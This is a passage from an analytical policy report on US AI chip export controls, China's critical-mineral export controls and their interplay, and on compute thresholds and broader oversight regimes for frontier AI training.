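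A much larger gap is that the rule covers only data centres outside the United States. According to National Law Review, it regulates exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not apply to a chip installed in Virginia. McGuire predicts that Chinese companies will move their rented computing from Johor in Malaysia to Northern Virginia until the government closes the gap. He thinks the Commerce Department could close it immediately, but that is doubtful if its authority over foreign rental is unclear.

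Chinese use of data centres in Virginia would be easier to control in other ways. American investigators could demand records from the operator without asking a foreign government, and no one would have to search for smuggled hardware. But easier supervision wouldn't reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers, so the gap could undo much of the effect of a rule meant to deny them that power. A government that mainly wanted to supervise training might prefer that it take place on its own territory.

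### CoCom's growing lists

The United States has tried before to keep a list of controlled technology short. From 1949 to 1994 it coordinated its controls on exports to the Soviet bloc with Japan and most of its NATO allies through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. CoCom had no treaty, and its members negotiated lists of banned goods in Paris. Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from its history. The first is that controls expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages suppliers to defect. The second is that the target obtains much of the technology anyway. The third is that even close allies quarrel over the controls, as CoCom's members did under conditions more favourable to cooperation than today's.

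Closing leaks was only one reason CoCom's lists grew. Officials had meant to restrict military goods and leave ordinary trade alone, but the same technology often had both military and civilian uses. In 1976 an American report argued for controlling the knowledge of how to make products as well as the products themselves. It even suggested controlling ordinary commercial computers, on the grounds that they prepared Soviet society to use advanced technology. Presidents also used export controls to punish Soviet conduct, and members of Congress publicised any sale that seemed to have helped the Soviet army. Officials risked little by keeping a harmless item on the list, but might be blamed later for removing it. In the 1980s the Pentagon still wanted controls on personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

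Similar pressures exist now. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno about fighting every day to keep the "yard" small against demands from the Pentagon and other agencies. After a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, Washington added six Chinese aerospace firms to its trade blacklist. BIS made most of its changes to the chip limits in response to particular products, the A800, H800 and H20, but those products can't explain the blacklisting.

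It is harder to show that longer lists weakened enforcement. Lind and Mastanduno report that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when it kept to a narrow list, and had more trouble in the 1970s and 1980s. But the Soviet Union was also spying more by then, and by the early 1980s it had assigned about a thousand KGB agents to stealing technology. Relations between the blocs had also improved for a time, and CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year to sell controlled goods. Any of these changes could have weakened the controls even if the list had stayed short.

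Some of the most damaging sales also involved machines that belonged on even a short list. Under one exception, an American company sold the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably improved Soviet missile guidance. Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg broke the rules by selling milling machines that the Soviet navy used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba refused at first, but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment, which the French government excused as only "slightly above" CoCom's limits. Toshiba's decision is better evidence for covering every supplier than for shortening the list.

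How much technology got through is also in dispute. The Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 years between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s. The case study discussed by Broadberry and Harrison found that espionage replaced only a little of what the embargo blocked. The Pentagon was asking for tighter controls, so it had a reason to stress the losses, and some of the technology it counted may have arrived through legal trade. But even a small part of the blocked trade could have included the few machines that mattered most to the Soviet military.

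Some differences between today's controls and CoCom's help the United States, and others help China. Under its Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States can now restrict many foreign companies without waiting for allies to agree on a shared list. Some key inputs also have far fewer suppliers. Only one company sells EUV machines, while every Cold War machine tool had more than one seller. But Chinese companies are good at copying and spreading the Western technology they obtain, and Soviet factories were poor at both, so each leak may now do more harm. China also trades far more with America's allies than the Soviet Union did, which makes cooperating with the controls more expensive for them.

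Today, an ally that dislikes a control can also defect by adopting it late, as Japan and the Netherlands have often done with equipment, so it has little need to allow secret sales. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, would not prevent this, because its members make their own licensing decisions, and Russia is one of them. Lind and Mastanduno's warning about allies therefore applies strongly to equipment from several countries and to foreign data centres, but less to a control that depends on one company and one government.

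### Costs and leaks

The November rule controls users more broadly than CoCom did, but it is narrower than the Diffusion Rule in some respects. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) contrasts the five countries the rule added with the worldwide licensing it formally replaced. BIS also dropped the control on model weights. But the remote-access limit is less than half the old yearly allowance for small buyers, and it counts all capacity rented to covered companies at linked sites instead of one customer's purchases. Most friendly countries therefore face fewer licence requirements than under the Diffusion Rule, while a data centre with Chinese clients faces a stricter limit.

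The new restrictions are already causing concern in South-East Asia. IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation* reports that shares in two Malaysian data-centre contractors fell by nearly 20 per cent the day after the announcement, and those of YTL Power, an Nvidia partner, by almost 10 per cent. Malaysia has attracted 385.7 billion ringgit of data-centre investment since 2021, and Thailand about $22.6 billion. Share prices fell partly because these companies had benefited from Chinese demand and investors expect the rule to work. Investors also expect harm to legitimate projects that may wait months for chips.

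That burden falls on governments whose help Washington needs. Singapore said it was studying the rule and seeking "trusted access" for its companies. It is also investigating Megaspeed and other firms, and its home affairs ministry has complained that American authorities gave little help, especially on Super Micro. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and blacklisting. Such threats could make governments cooperate, but CoCom's history suggests that they also cause lasting resentment. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

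The loss of sales may be smaller than these reactions suggest. As long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip that a Malaysian operator can't buy goes to another customer. Asian operators have also begun to offer their Chinese clients' capacity to Americans. The loss would grow if demand for chips weakened or if Chinese companies switched permanently to Huawei. Even if sales hold up, BIS must review every license application for the five countries individually, and it already has more enforcement cases than it can handle.

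If the aim is to deny China AI computing power, the leaks are large enough to justify a considerable burden. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power, and the millions of dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC kept its production going for two years. The limit on remote access and the checks on chip designers address these two routes directly, but neither closes its route completely. The value of the remote-access limit also depends heavily on what Washington does about data centres in the United States.

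The case for requiring licenses for exports to five particular countries is weaker. The requirement will probably hinder existing smuggling networks for a while, but McGuire expects smugglers to move to countries that BIS has not listed, such as Nepal or Bhutan. He proposes that the United States should at least be able to see every purchase of hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips anywhere in the world, and perhaps to veto it. A veto would restore much of the worldwide licensing that BIS has just abolished, though only for very large buyers.

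## How China's mineral controls answer chip controls

China's strongest answer to the remote-access rule of November 2026 would have been to stop selling minerals. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in radar and other high-frequency electronics. It also meets more than 90 per cent of American demand for rare earths, a group of seventeen metals, some of which are used to make the strongest magnets. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) places China's chokepoints near the mine and American ones near the finished chip in the same supply chains.

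Using a chokepoint tends to weaken it. If a threat works, neither side loses any trade, but carrying it out reduces the seller's revenue and gives buyers a reason to pay for other sources. In 2010 China threatened to block rare-earth exports to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Nath and Bean report in *China's Critical Mineral Export Controls* that Japan then cut its dependence on Chinese rare earths from nearly 100 per cent to 60 per cent by 2021. If the elasticity of substitution were 3, losing Chinese supply would have raised Japan's costs tenfold when China's share was 99 per cent, but only 1.6-fold at 60 per cent.

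Threats also lose value over time because the target, once warned, can stockpile. If a country never carries out its threats, others may stop believing them.

### Threatening firms or governments

In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) ask whether a powerful country should direct its threats at foreign companies or at their government. In their model, the powerful country sells an input to a smaller country and wants it to give up a rival's technology. One industry in the smaller country, say carmaking, needs the input but doesn't use the rival's technology. Another, say telecoms, uses both, and the technology becomes more valuable to each telecoms firm as others adopt it.

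Suppose, with invented figures, that the technology is worth 100 to the telecoms industry if every firm uses it, but only 60 once most have dropped it. Losing the input would cost telecoms firms 70 and carmakers 20. If the powerful country threatens telecoms firms one by one, each expects the others to give in. Its share of the 70 loss would then be larger than its share of the 60 the technology is still worth, so it gives in too. The government decides for everyone. It would lose 90 by keeping the technology and 100 by giving it up, so it refuses to give it up entirely.

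Now suppose losing the input would cost telecoms firms only 40 and carmakers 70. Telecoms firms would keep at least some of the technology, since 40 is less than 60. But the government would give it up to avoid a total loss of 110. Threatening the government therefore works better when the industry that depends on the input isn't the one whose behaviour matters.

American carmakers and arms manufacturers need China's magnets, but only Washington can relax the chip controls. Beijing therefore has to press the US government through companies that have no say over those controls. The United States has more choice, because it can press either ASML or the Dutch government to keep lithography tools out of China.

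The model explains little about how leverage declines, because it assumes that the smaller country's government takes no precautions before the threat. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption matters.

### From licences to a truce

China began by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium (a metal used in infrared lenses and optical fibre) in the summer of 2023, and added graphite and antimony over the next year or so. Exporters had to report who was buying and why. Nath and Bean think Beijing wanted this information partly to map who depended on China.

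On 3 December 2024, one day after Washington announced its controls on HBM and chipmaking tools, China banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, it required licences to export seven rare earths, and the magnets that contain them, to any country. An October expansion would have covered products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025), President Trump responded by threatening a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on critical software exports.

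Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month. China suspended the October controls for a year and its ban on mineral exports to the United States until 27 November 2026. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports. On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the export ban by two months.

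| Chinese measure | Announced | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | July 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for American military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | In force |
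| Wider controls on rare earths, battery materials and industrial diamonds | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), said that China had suspended only the restrictions aimed at the United States and kept its general licensing system. Beijing can still slow shipments by delaying licences, without ending the truce.

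### Gallium and germanium under the ban

The ban is a second test of Olson's argument that a rich economy can usually work around the loss of an "essential" input. *Sand Slipping Through Fingers*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, compares American consumption, substitution and prices before and after the controls. It finds that reported gallium consumption rose slightly in most years and dipped only in 2023.

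US imports changed much more than consumption did. Imports of gallium arsenide wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut many high-frequency chips, fell from 424,000 kilograms in 2022 to 110,000 in 2025. American firms made more wafers at home, and imports of gallium metal more than tripled by weight in 2025. Takshashila Institution attributes the fall in wafer imports to China's controls. The fall probably had other causes too, because China had supplied less than 5 per cent of those wafers before the controls, and most of the fall came in 2023, when licensing applied for only five months.

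American imports of gallium metal came mainly from Japan, Germany and Canada. Buyers had started moving to these suppliers before the controls, and China's share of the imports fell from 55 per cent in 2016–2019 to 21 per cent in 2019–2022. But because nearly all primary gallium came from China, much of the metal from other countries was probably either Chinese gallium that they had purified or gallium recycled from scrap. The United States may therefore still have depended on Chinese gallium bought through other countries, much as Chinese buyers got American chips through Malaysia.

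Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages and that some companies rerouted shipments through third countries. Individual firms could well have run short while national consumption held steady. China's rules forbid such rerouting, but Rhodium Group's *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* reports that China's commerce ministry lacked qualified staff abroad to check end users.

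Stockpiles seem to have mattered more for germanium. Imports averaged 13,500 kilograms a year in 2021 and 2022, rose to 22,000 in 2023 and 21,000 in 2024, then fell to about 7,000 in 2025. If users needed 13,500 kilograms a year, buyers imported 16,000 kilograms more than needed before the ban and 6,500 less in its first year. The extra metal would cover a yearly shortfall of that size for about two and a half years.

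The United States also imported more germanium dioxide, nearly all of it from Belgium and Canada, and exported less germanium. Recyclers recover the metal from factory scrap and old military optics, including sensors from Apache helicopters. There are no annual figures for American germanium consumption, so the Takshashila Institution infers from trade data that consumption didn't fall.

The price of high-purity gallium more than tripled on international retail markets, and high-purity germanium rose to about two and a half times its January 2023 price. But the United States spent only about $15 million on imported gallium metal in 2025, and the US Geological Survey had estimated that losing both gallium and germanium from China could cost the American economy $3.4 billion. Users with that much at stake can pay several times the old price, which brings in other sellers.

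Nath and Bean cite Chinese customs data that show no direct shipments of either metal to the United States in 2024. If those records are complete, direct supply had stopped almost a year before the eleven-month ban began, so the cutoff lasted nearly two years and is a fairer test than the ban alone.

Defence could still face serious trouble that national totals don't show. Takshashila Institution notes that gallium chips are hard to replace in military equipment, and the ban on exports to military users remains in force. The totals also omit minerals inside imported products. Rhodium Group finds that the world generally buys more Chinese critical minerals inside goods such as wafers, magnets and batteries than as raw materials.

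The Takshashila Institution distinguishes countries that dominate a market through low prices from those that dominate because nobody else knows how to make the product. China dominates gallium through low prices. Other countries could produce it as a by-product of refining aluminium or zinc, as the United States did about forty years ago. Advanced lithography depends on know-how that others lack, so higher prices alone won't produce a rival to ASML.

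A country that dominates a market only because its prices are low can still defend its position by flooding that market after competitors invest. New gallium producers therefore need subsidies or guaranteed prices. In November 2025 the Pentagon awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium from industrial waste.

### Why rare earths caused more trouble

Beijing's rare earth controls produced results much sooner. Washington agreed to the Busan truce less than seven months after Beijing required licences for rare earth exports. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) says China's export controls helped make Washington back down. The negotiations also covered tariffs and farm purchases, so the rare earth controls don't fully explain the truce.

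The shortages continued during the truce because the April licence requirements remained in force. At the end of September 2026, dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, cost 16.3 times as much in Europe as in China, according to Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026). For yttrium, which protects turbine blades, UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions* gives a ratio of about 125. Part of the increase came from American buyers, who were bidding for non-Chinese material before 1 January 2027, when a Pentagon rule will bar the military from buying magnets with Chinese content.

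Three things made these metals harder to replace than gallium:

- **Processing.** Many countries have rare-earth deposits, but few can separate the metals. The head of Rare Earths Americas, a mining company that would gain from new investment, told Fastmarkets that the Western world separated essentially no heavy rare earths.

- **Stocks.** Gallium and germanium users had sixteen months of licensing in which to prepare for the ban. Japan's yttrium imports from China fell from 51,000 kilograms in September 2025 to 4,000 a year later, and by October the Financial Times was reporting that its stocks could run out within months.

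- **Time to build.** The Australian company Lynas plans to start making yttrium in Malaysia only in 2028, three years after the licences began. Carnegie Endowment warned before those licences that the scattered magnet plants outside China could not fill the gap left by a ban.

New mines would solve only part of this problem. Making magnets is a low-margin business that needs experienced workers. Rhodium Group reports that Japan's effort to avoid Chinese rare earths seems to have driven some magnet makers to countries where they could use Chinese materials freely. Japan's average dependence on China of 60 per cent also hid its heavier dependence for some individual metals. In 2026, sixteen years after the first warning, Japan received no dysprosium or terbium oxide from China.

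Export licences let Beijing favour some customers over others. Hsiao (2026), in *China's magnet exports hit record highs*, reports that worldwide sales reached a record in the first half of 2026 while China restricted sales to the United States and Japan. American buyers received 512 tonnes of magnets in August, 13 per cent less than a year earlier, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). Because China has reduced these shipments without stopping them, it can still threaten deeper cuts.

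### Speed, replacement and cost

The American and Chinese chokepoints differ in how quickly they harm the target, how long the target needs to replace the restricted goods, and how much they harm the country that uses them.

| Chokepoint | Speed of effect | Time to replace | Cost to the country using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips (US) | Slow, because installed chips keep working | Perhaps ten years or more for the best chips | Lost sales, unless other customers buy the chips |
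| Rented computing power (US) | Days to months | The same as for chips | Lost chip sales and friction with countries that host data centres |
| Gallium and germanium (China) | No clear fall in American consumption during the ban | Probably a few years with high prices or subsidies | Little lost revenue |
| Heavy rare earths and magnets (China) | Months | Several years, and longer for a full magnet industry | Little so far, but customers are funding competitors |

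Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* estimates that China is at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports that the remote-access rule led Tencent to warn of delays to its next model two days after BIS released it, and led bankers to pause work on a $480 million loan for chips to serve ByteDance. But the rule may affect less of China's supply than earlier estimates implied. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented chips at about a fifth of China's AI computing power, well below its previous estimate.

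China's revenue from rare earth exports has risen while it restricts them. The Tribune's *China's rare earth export value surges 46.4 pc to USD 584.3 million* (2026) reports that in the first ten months of 2026 China exported 8.7 per cent less by weight but earned 46.4 per cent more. The average price per tonne therefore rose by about 60 per cent, although a change in the mix of products could explain part of that. These exports, which exclude magnets, were worth only $584 million, so China risks little revenue by withholding supplies that much larger industries need.

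China's strongest mineral control takes effect faster than a ban on chip sales, but the United States and its allies can probably replace the supply it restricts sooner than China can replace foreign advanced chipmaking. This gives Beijing a reason to use its leverage while it lasts, and Washington a reason to avoid a confrontation until new plants are running. The advantage will shift towards Washington only if someone pays for those plants and keeps them open when Chinese prices fall.

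### Did minerals change chip policy?

The Busan truce is the clearest case of one export control being traded for another. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) says the United States reportedly agreed to delay its Affiliates Rule while China paused the October controls. That rule would have extended American trade restrictions to foreign subsidiaries at least half owned by blacklisted companies. A few months earlier, Washington had also allowed H20 sales to resume, reportedly in return for concessions on minerals.

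Both cases suggest that mineral pressure won China some relief but didn't end the chip controls. After the truce, Trump said Nvidia's Blackwell chips would still not go to China. The H200 licences began during the truce, so mineral pressure may have contributed to them, but Nvidia's lobbying may also explain them, and the timing alone doesn't show which mattered.

The remote-access rule is evidence that China's mineral controls do not strongly deter US chip controls. BIS released the rule two days before Trump arrived in Shenzhen to meet Xi and eleven days before the mineral ban was due to return. China said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures, but it extended the suspension of the ban eight days after the rule's release. ChinaTalk calls the rule "long-delayed". Fear of losing rare earths may have contributed to the delay, but critics also accused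 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of stalling action on chip smuggling.

Beijing's reasons for holding back also have to be inferred. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV that reimposing the rare-earth controls would destroy the truce, and that China's best chance of stopping further chip controls was to stay on good terms with Trump. Beijing may also have judged that a gallium ban would achieve little, given the results of the last one. On 30 November it did announce export licences for advanced humanoid robots, but The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) links these to American restrictions on foreign robots in July rather than to the chip rule.

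Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer was still asking Vice Premier He Lifeng for concrete steps to increase rare earth supplies. If Washington eases enforcement of the remote-access rule and Chinese shipments of dysprosium and yttrium then recover, there will be stronger evidence that the two governments struck a bargain, but confirming it would still require an official account of the talks.

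## Controlling hardware compared with overseeing AI activities

Governments use export controls to keep chips and minerals from a particular country. A universal rule, such as a ban on training very powerful models without safety tests, also has to bind domestic companies, which will go on buying chips. A government can enforce such a rule by monitoring the hardware or by overseeing how companies train, release and use their models.

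### The case for hardware

Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and frontier training needs a great many of them. Even Ball (2025), a critic of compute controls, accepts in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that this makes hardware much easier for governments to track than software.

Several laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. An H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second at full speed. If a training run achieves half of that (an assumption), one chip completes this many operations in 100 days:

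989.5 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 8,640,000 seconds = 4.3 × 10^21

A developer would need about 23,400 H100s to reach 10^26 operations in 100 days, and the servers would draw about 30 megawatts. Few organisations can assemble that much hardware, and even fewer can do so unnoticed.

Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that a frontier training run uses 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the resulting model. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves copies on many chips, and there is no reliable way to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that favours an international halt, concludes that restraining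 training is much easier than containing a dangerous model afterwards.

### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that governments treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They note that both are difficult to make, and argue that computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a bomb's yield. Under their plan, sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips and the recipient, officers would visit sites to check that the chips were still there, and owners would have to prove they had destroyed obsolete ones. The aim is mainly to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states.

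Their main evidence is a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train models and their scores on standard tests. Even this strong correlation leaves more room for exceptions than it seems to. If training computing power varied across the models with a standard deviation of a factor of 100 (an invented figure), then at a correlation of 0.95, models with the same score would still typically differ about fourfold in computing power. A correlation across models also doesn't show that the computing power needed for one capability stays the same over time.

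Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given AI capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the enriched uranium needed for a bomb fell at even the slowest of those rates, a bomb that first required 25 kilograms would require only 2.8 kilograms two years later, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller thefts.

Another problem with the comparison is that a second bomb needs as much uranium as the first, while a second copy of a model needs only storage and enough chips to run it. In this respect, AI chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium, and the model's weights are like the uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this, because they also want much tighter security around weights.

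Chips are easier to control than uranium in some ways. A chip can help verify its own location, and its makers could design it to shut down if someone moves it. Chips also become obsolete within years, while uranium remains usable. But ordinary businesses buy chips by the million for harmless work, so an inspector learns much less from finding a chip than from finding highly enriched uranium. The comparison therefore supports keeping records of new chips, but is little help in deciding how to control models that people have already trained on them.

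### Training-compute thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly chosen an intermediate option, the training-compute threshold, which places extra duties only on developers whose training run or model exceeds a set number of operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the European and US federal thresholds, and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes the template that three US states now share.

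| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk and adds duties |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked | Developers had to report to the government |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | Developers disclose their safety practices |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Developers publish a report by the time they release a model |
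| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits of large developers |

The states reserve their most demanding duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York leaves out companies that only use, host or build on other companies' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These laws select a few companies by how much hardware they use and then regulate what those companies do, without limiting how large a model anyone may train.

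Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's count of operations includes later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and reinforcement learning. Without this provision, a developer could stay under the threshold by stopping the original training run just below 10^26 operations and doing the rest of the work afterwards.

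### How a fixed threshold erodes

If efficiency improves by a factor of a each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need this many after t years:

C ÷ a^t

The table starts from a capability that needs 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | Needed after 1 year | Needed after 2 years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
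| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

The top and bottom rows are the ends of Barnett's range. The slowest rate is close to the 2.8-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found for language models up to 2023. Even at the slowest rate, a capability that now takes just over the American threshold of computing power to train will take close to the European threshold in two years.

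The number of chips needed also shrinks. A 100-day run that needs 23,400 H100s today would, two years from now, need 2,600 at threefold yearly progress or 650 at sixfold. A government that wanted to keep preventing the same capability would have to lower its threshold and monitor many more, smaller sites.

Developers are training larger models, so a fixed threshold covers more of them over time. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Ball worries that such rules will eventually reach small firms that can't afford to comply, though the states' revenue test reduces that problem.

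A government that wants to supervise the few leading developers should raise the threshold as training runs grow. If it also wants to keep a particular dangerous capability from everyone, a single threshold will not serve both purposes for long, because the second requires lowering the threshold as methods improve.

The European Commission can change its threshold without the full approval of the European Parliament. California's procedure is slower. Its Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year but can only recommend changes. According to an official analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers.

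In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that regulators give models a broad set of tests and lower the computing-power threshold whenever a model reaches a given score with less computing power than before. Because current tests are imprecise, they would add a substantial safety margin. A larger margin would also bring more harmless models under the rule.

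### What hardware controls miss

Some dangerous models do not need a large training run of their own. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, which according to Ansari typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train it. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that means less than 10^24 operations, or at most about 234 H100s running for 100 days. Small specialised models may need even less.

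A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. New York's first version of the RAISE Act, published by the State Senate, covered any model made from a frontier model in this way, whatever its own training compute. The legislature later repealed that text and now defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The original wording would have closed a gap, but it would have been difficult to enforce. Regulators would have had to prove where a model's training data came from, which they could not have done by counting chips.

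Using more computing power to run a model can replace some of the computing power used to train it. The model can produce many answers and pick the best, or work through a problem at greater length. In Ansari's illustrative example, a capability needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can make many attempts. None of the thresholds he compares includes the computing power used to run models. Barnett replies that dangerous amounts of this computing power might still need large clusters, which governments could already be monitoring. Governments would then have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them.

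Finally, regulators cannot tell from chip records whether someone is using a permitted model for a harmful purpose. Ball imagines AI agents that defraud 10,000 people in a day. The chips running those agents might be properly documented and housed in a licensed data centre.

### What broader oversight would involve

Illinois has the most demanding of the state laws. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must report on a new model before releasing it, undergo an independent audit every year and report serious incidents. The law also protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

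To check compliance, an auditor needs access to test results, security arrangements and internal records, but doesn't usually need to read customers' conversations. Overseeing use is much more intrusive, because someone has to examine customers' requests, or at least know who the customers are and look for suspicious patterns. A training run may last months and have one customer, while a popular service receives requests constantly, many of them from other software.

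The tools for overseeing AI activities are fairly advanced. Ansari examined twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use, and found that the basic technology for fifteen was already used commercially. But he rated none of them adequate against a state that runs the models itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards that developers trained into a model. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

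Errors are a serious problem when software checks every request. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, of which 1,000 are part of serious crimes. If the software catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest, it will flag 990 criminal requests and about a million innocent ones. The service could then ban the flagged users or pay people to read their messages, but most of the people affected would have done nothing wrong.

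Oversight also gives power to whoever carries it out. Ball warns that a central regulator may come to depend on the expertise of the companies it regulates, and so defer to them. Other groups, such as lawyers or doctors, might press it to require that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work. A regulator that can read what people ask an AI model could also do more serious harm, especially under an authoritarian government.

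### A global regime that could halt training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also from MIRI, proposes using hardware to stop the most advanced AI development altogether. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. People could keep using existing models.

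The ban would start at a hundredth of the American states' threshold, so training DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations, would have been illegal. To enforce the limits, the coalition would forbid keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored sites. At half speed, 16 H100s take about 15 days to perform 10^22 operations and about four years to perform 10^24, so one unmonitored cluster would be of little use for a forbidden run.

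Fifteen of these clusters, linked over the internet without any loss of speed, could complete the run in 100 days. Real connections would slow them down, but methods for coping with this are improving. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, making the permitted clusters smaller, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

The plan would also restrict research. If researchers kept finding more efficient methods, smaller and smaller training runs would be enough to produce a dangerous model. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions on AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. They could verify compliance by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. The plan would therefore regulate what people may study as well as count chips, which makes it a very broad control.

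Scher and colleagues accept these measures because they think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. They say many experts put the risk from future AI at around 10 per cent, which they call unacceptable. They want an agreement because a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

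Critics can dispute the 10 per cent figure, which comes from opinion rather than measurement, but the best objection is that the regime needs more cooperation than its members are likely to give. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist. They also list drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI, the end of America's lead, possible leaks of secrets during inspections and some risk of authoritarian abuse.

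Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The precedent is useful, but governments owned those weapons, while private companies own most AI chips. He also recommends steps that would preserve the option of a halt without starting one, such as tracking chips and limiting direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power instead. These steps would make chips easier to find, but also make small companies more dependent on the large cloud providers.

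Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a halt with three alternatives: a national project to win the race, light regulation, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They rate the risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low under a halt, and the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium. They rate at least one of these risks as high under each alternative. Barnett and Scher support a halt, and their ratings assume that it works. An agreement that one side secretly broke could be more dangerous than no agreement.

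### Layered controls

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that people will get round any single point of control. It therefore proposes thresholds on training, limits on who can use advanced models and for what, and checks on cloud customers. Evaders would have to get past all of these at once, which is harder than getting past one.

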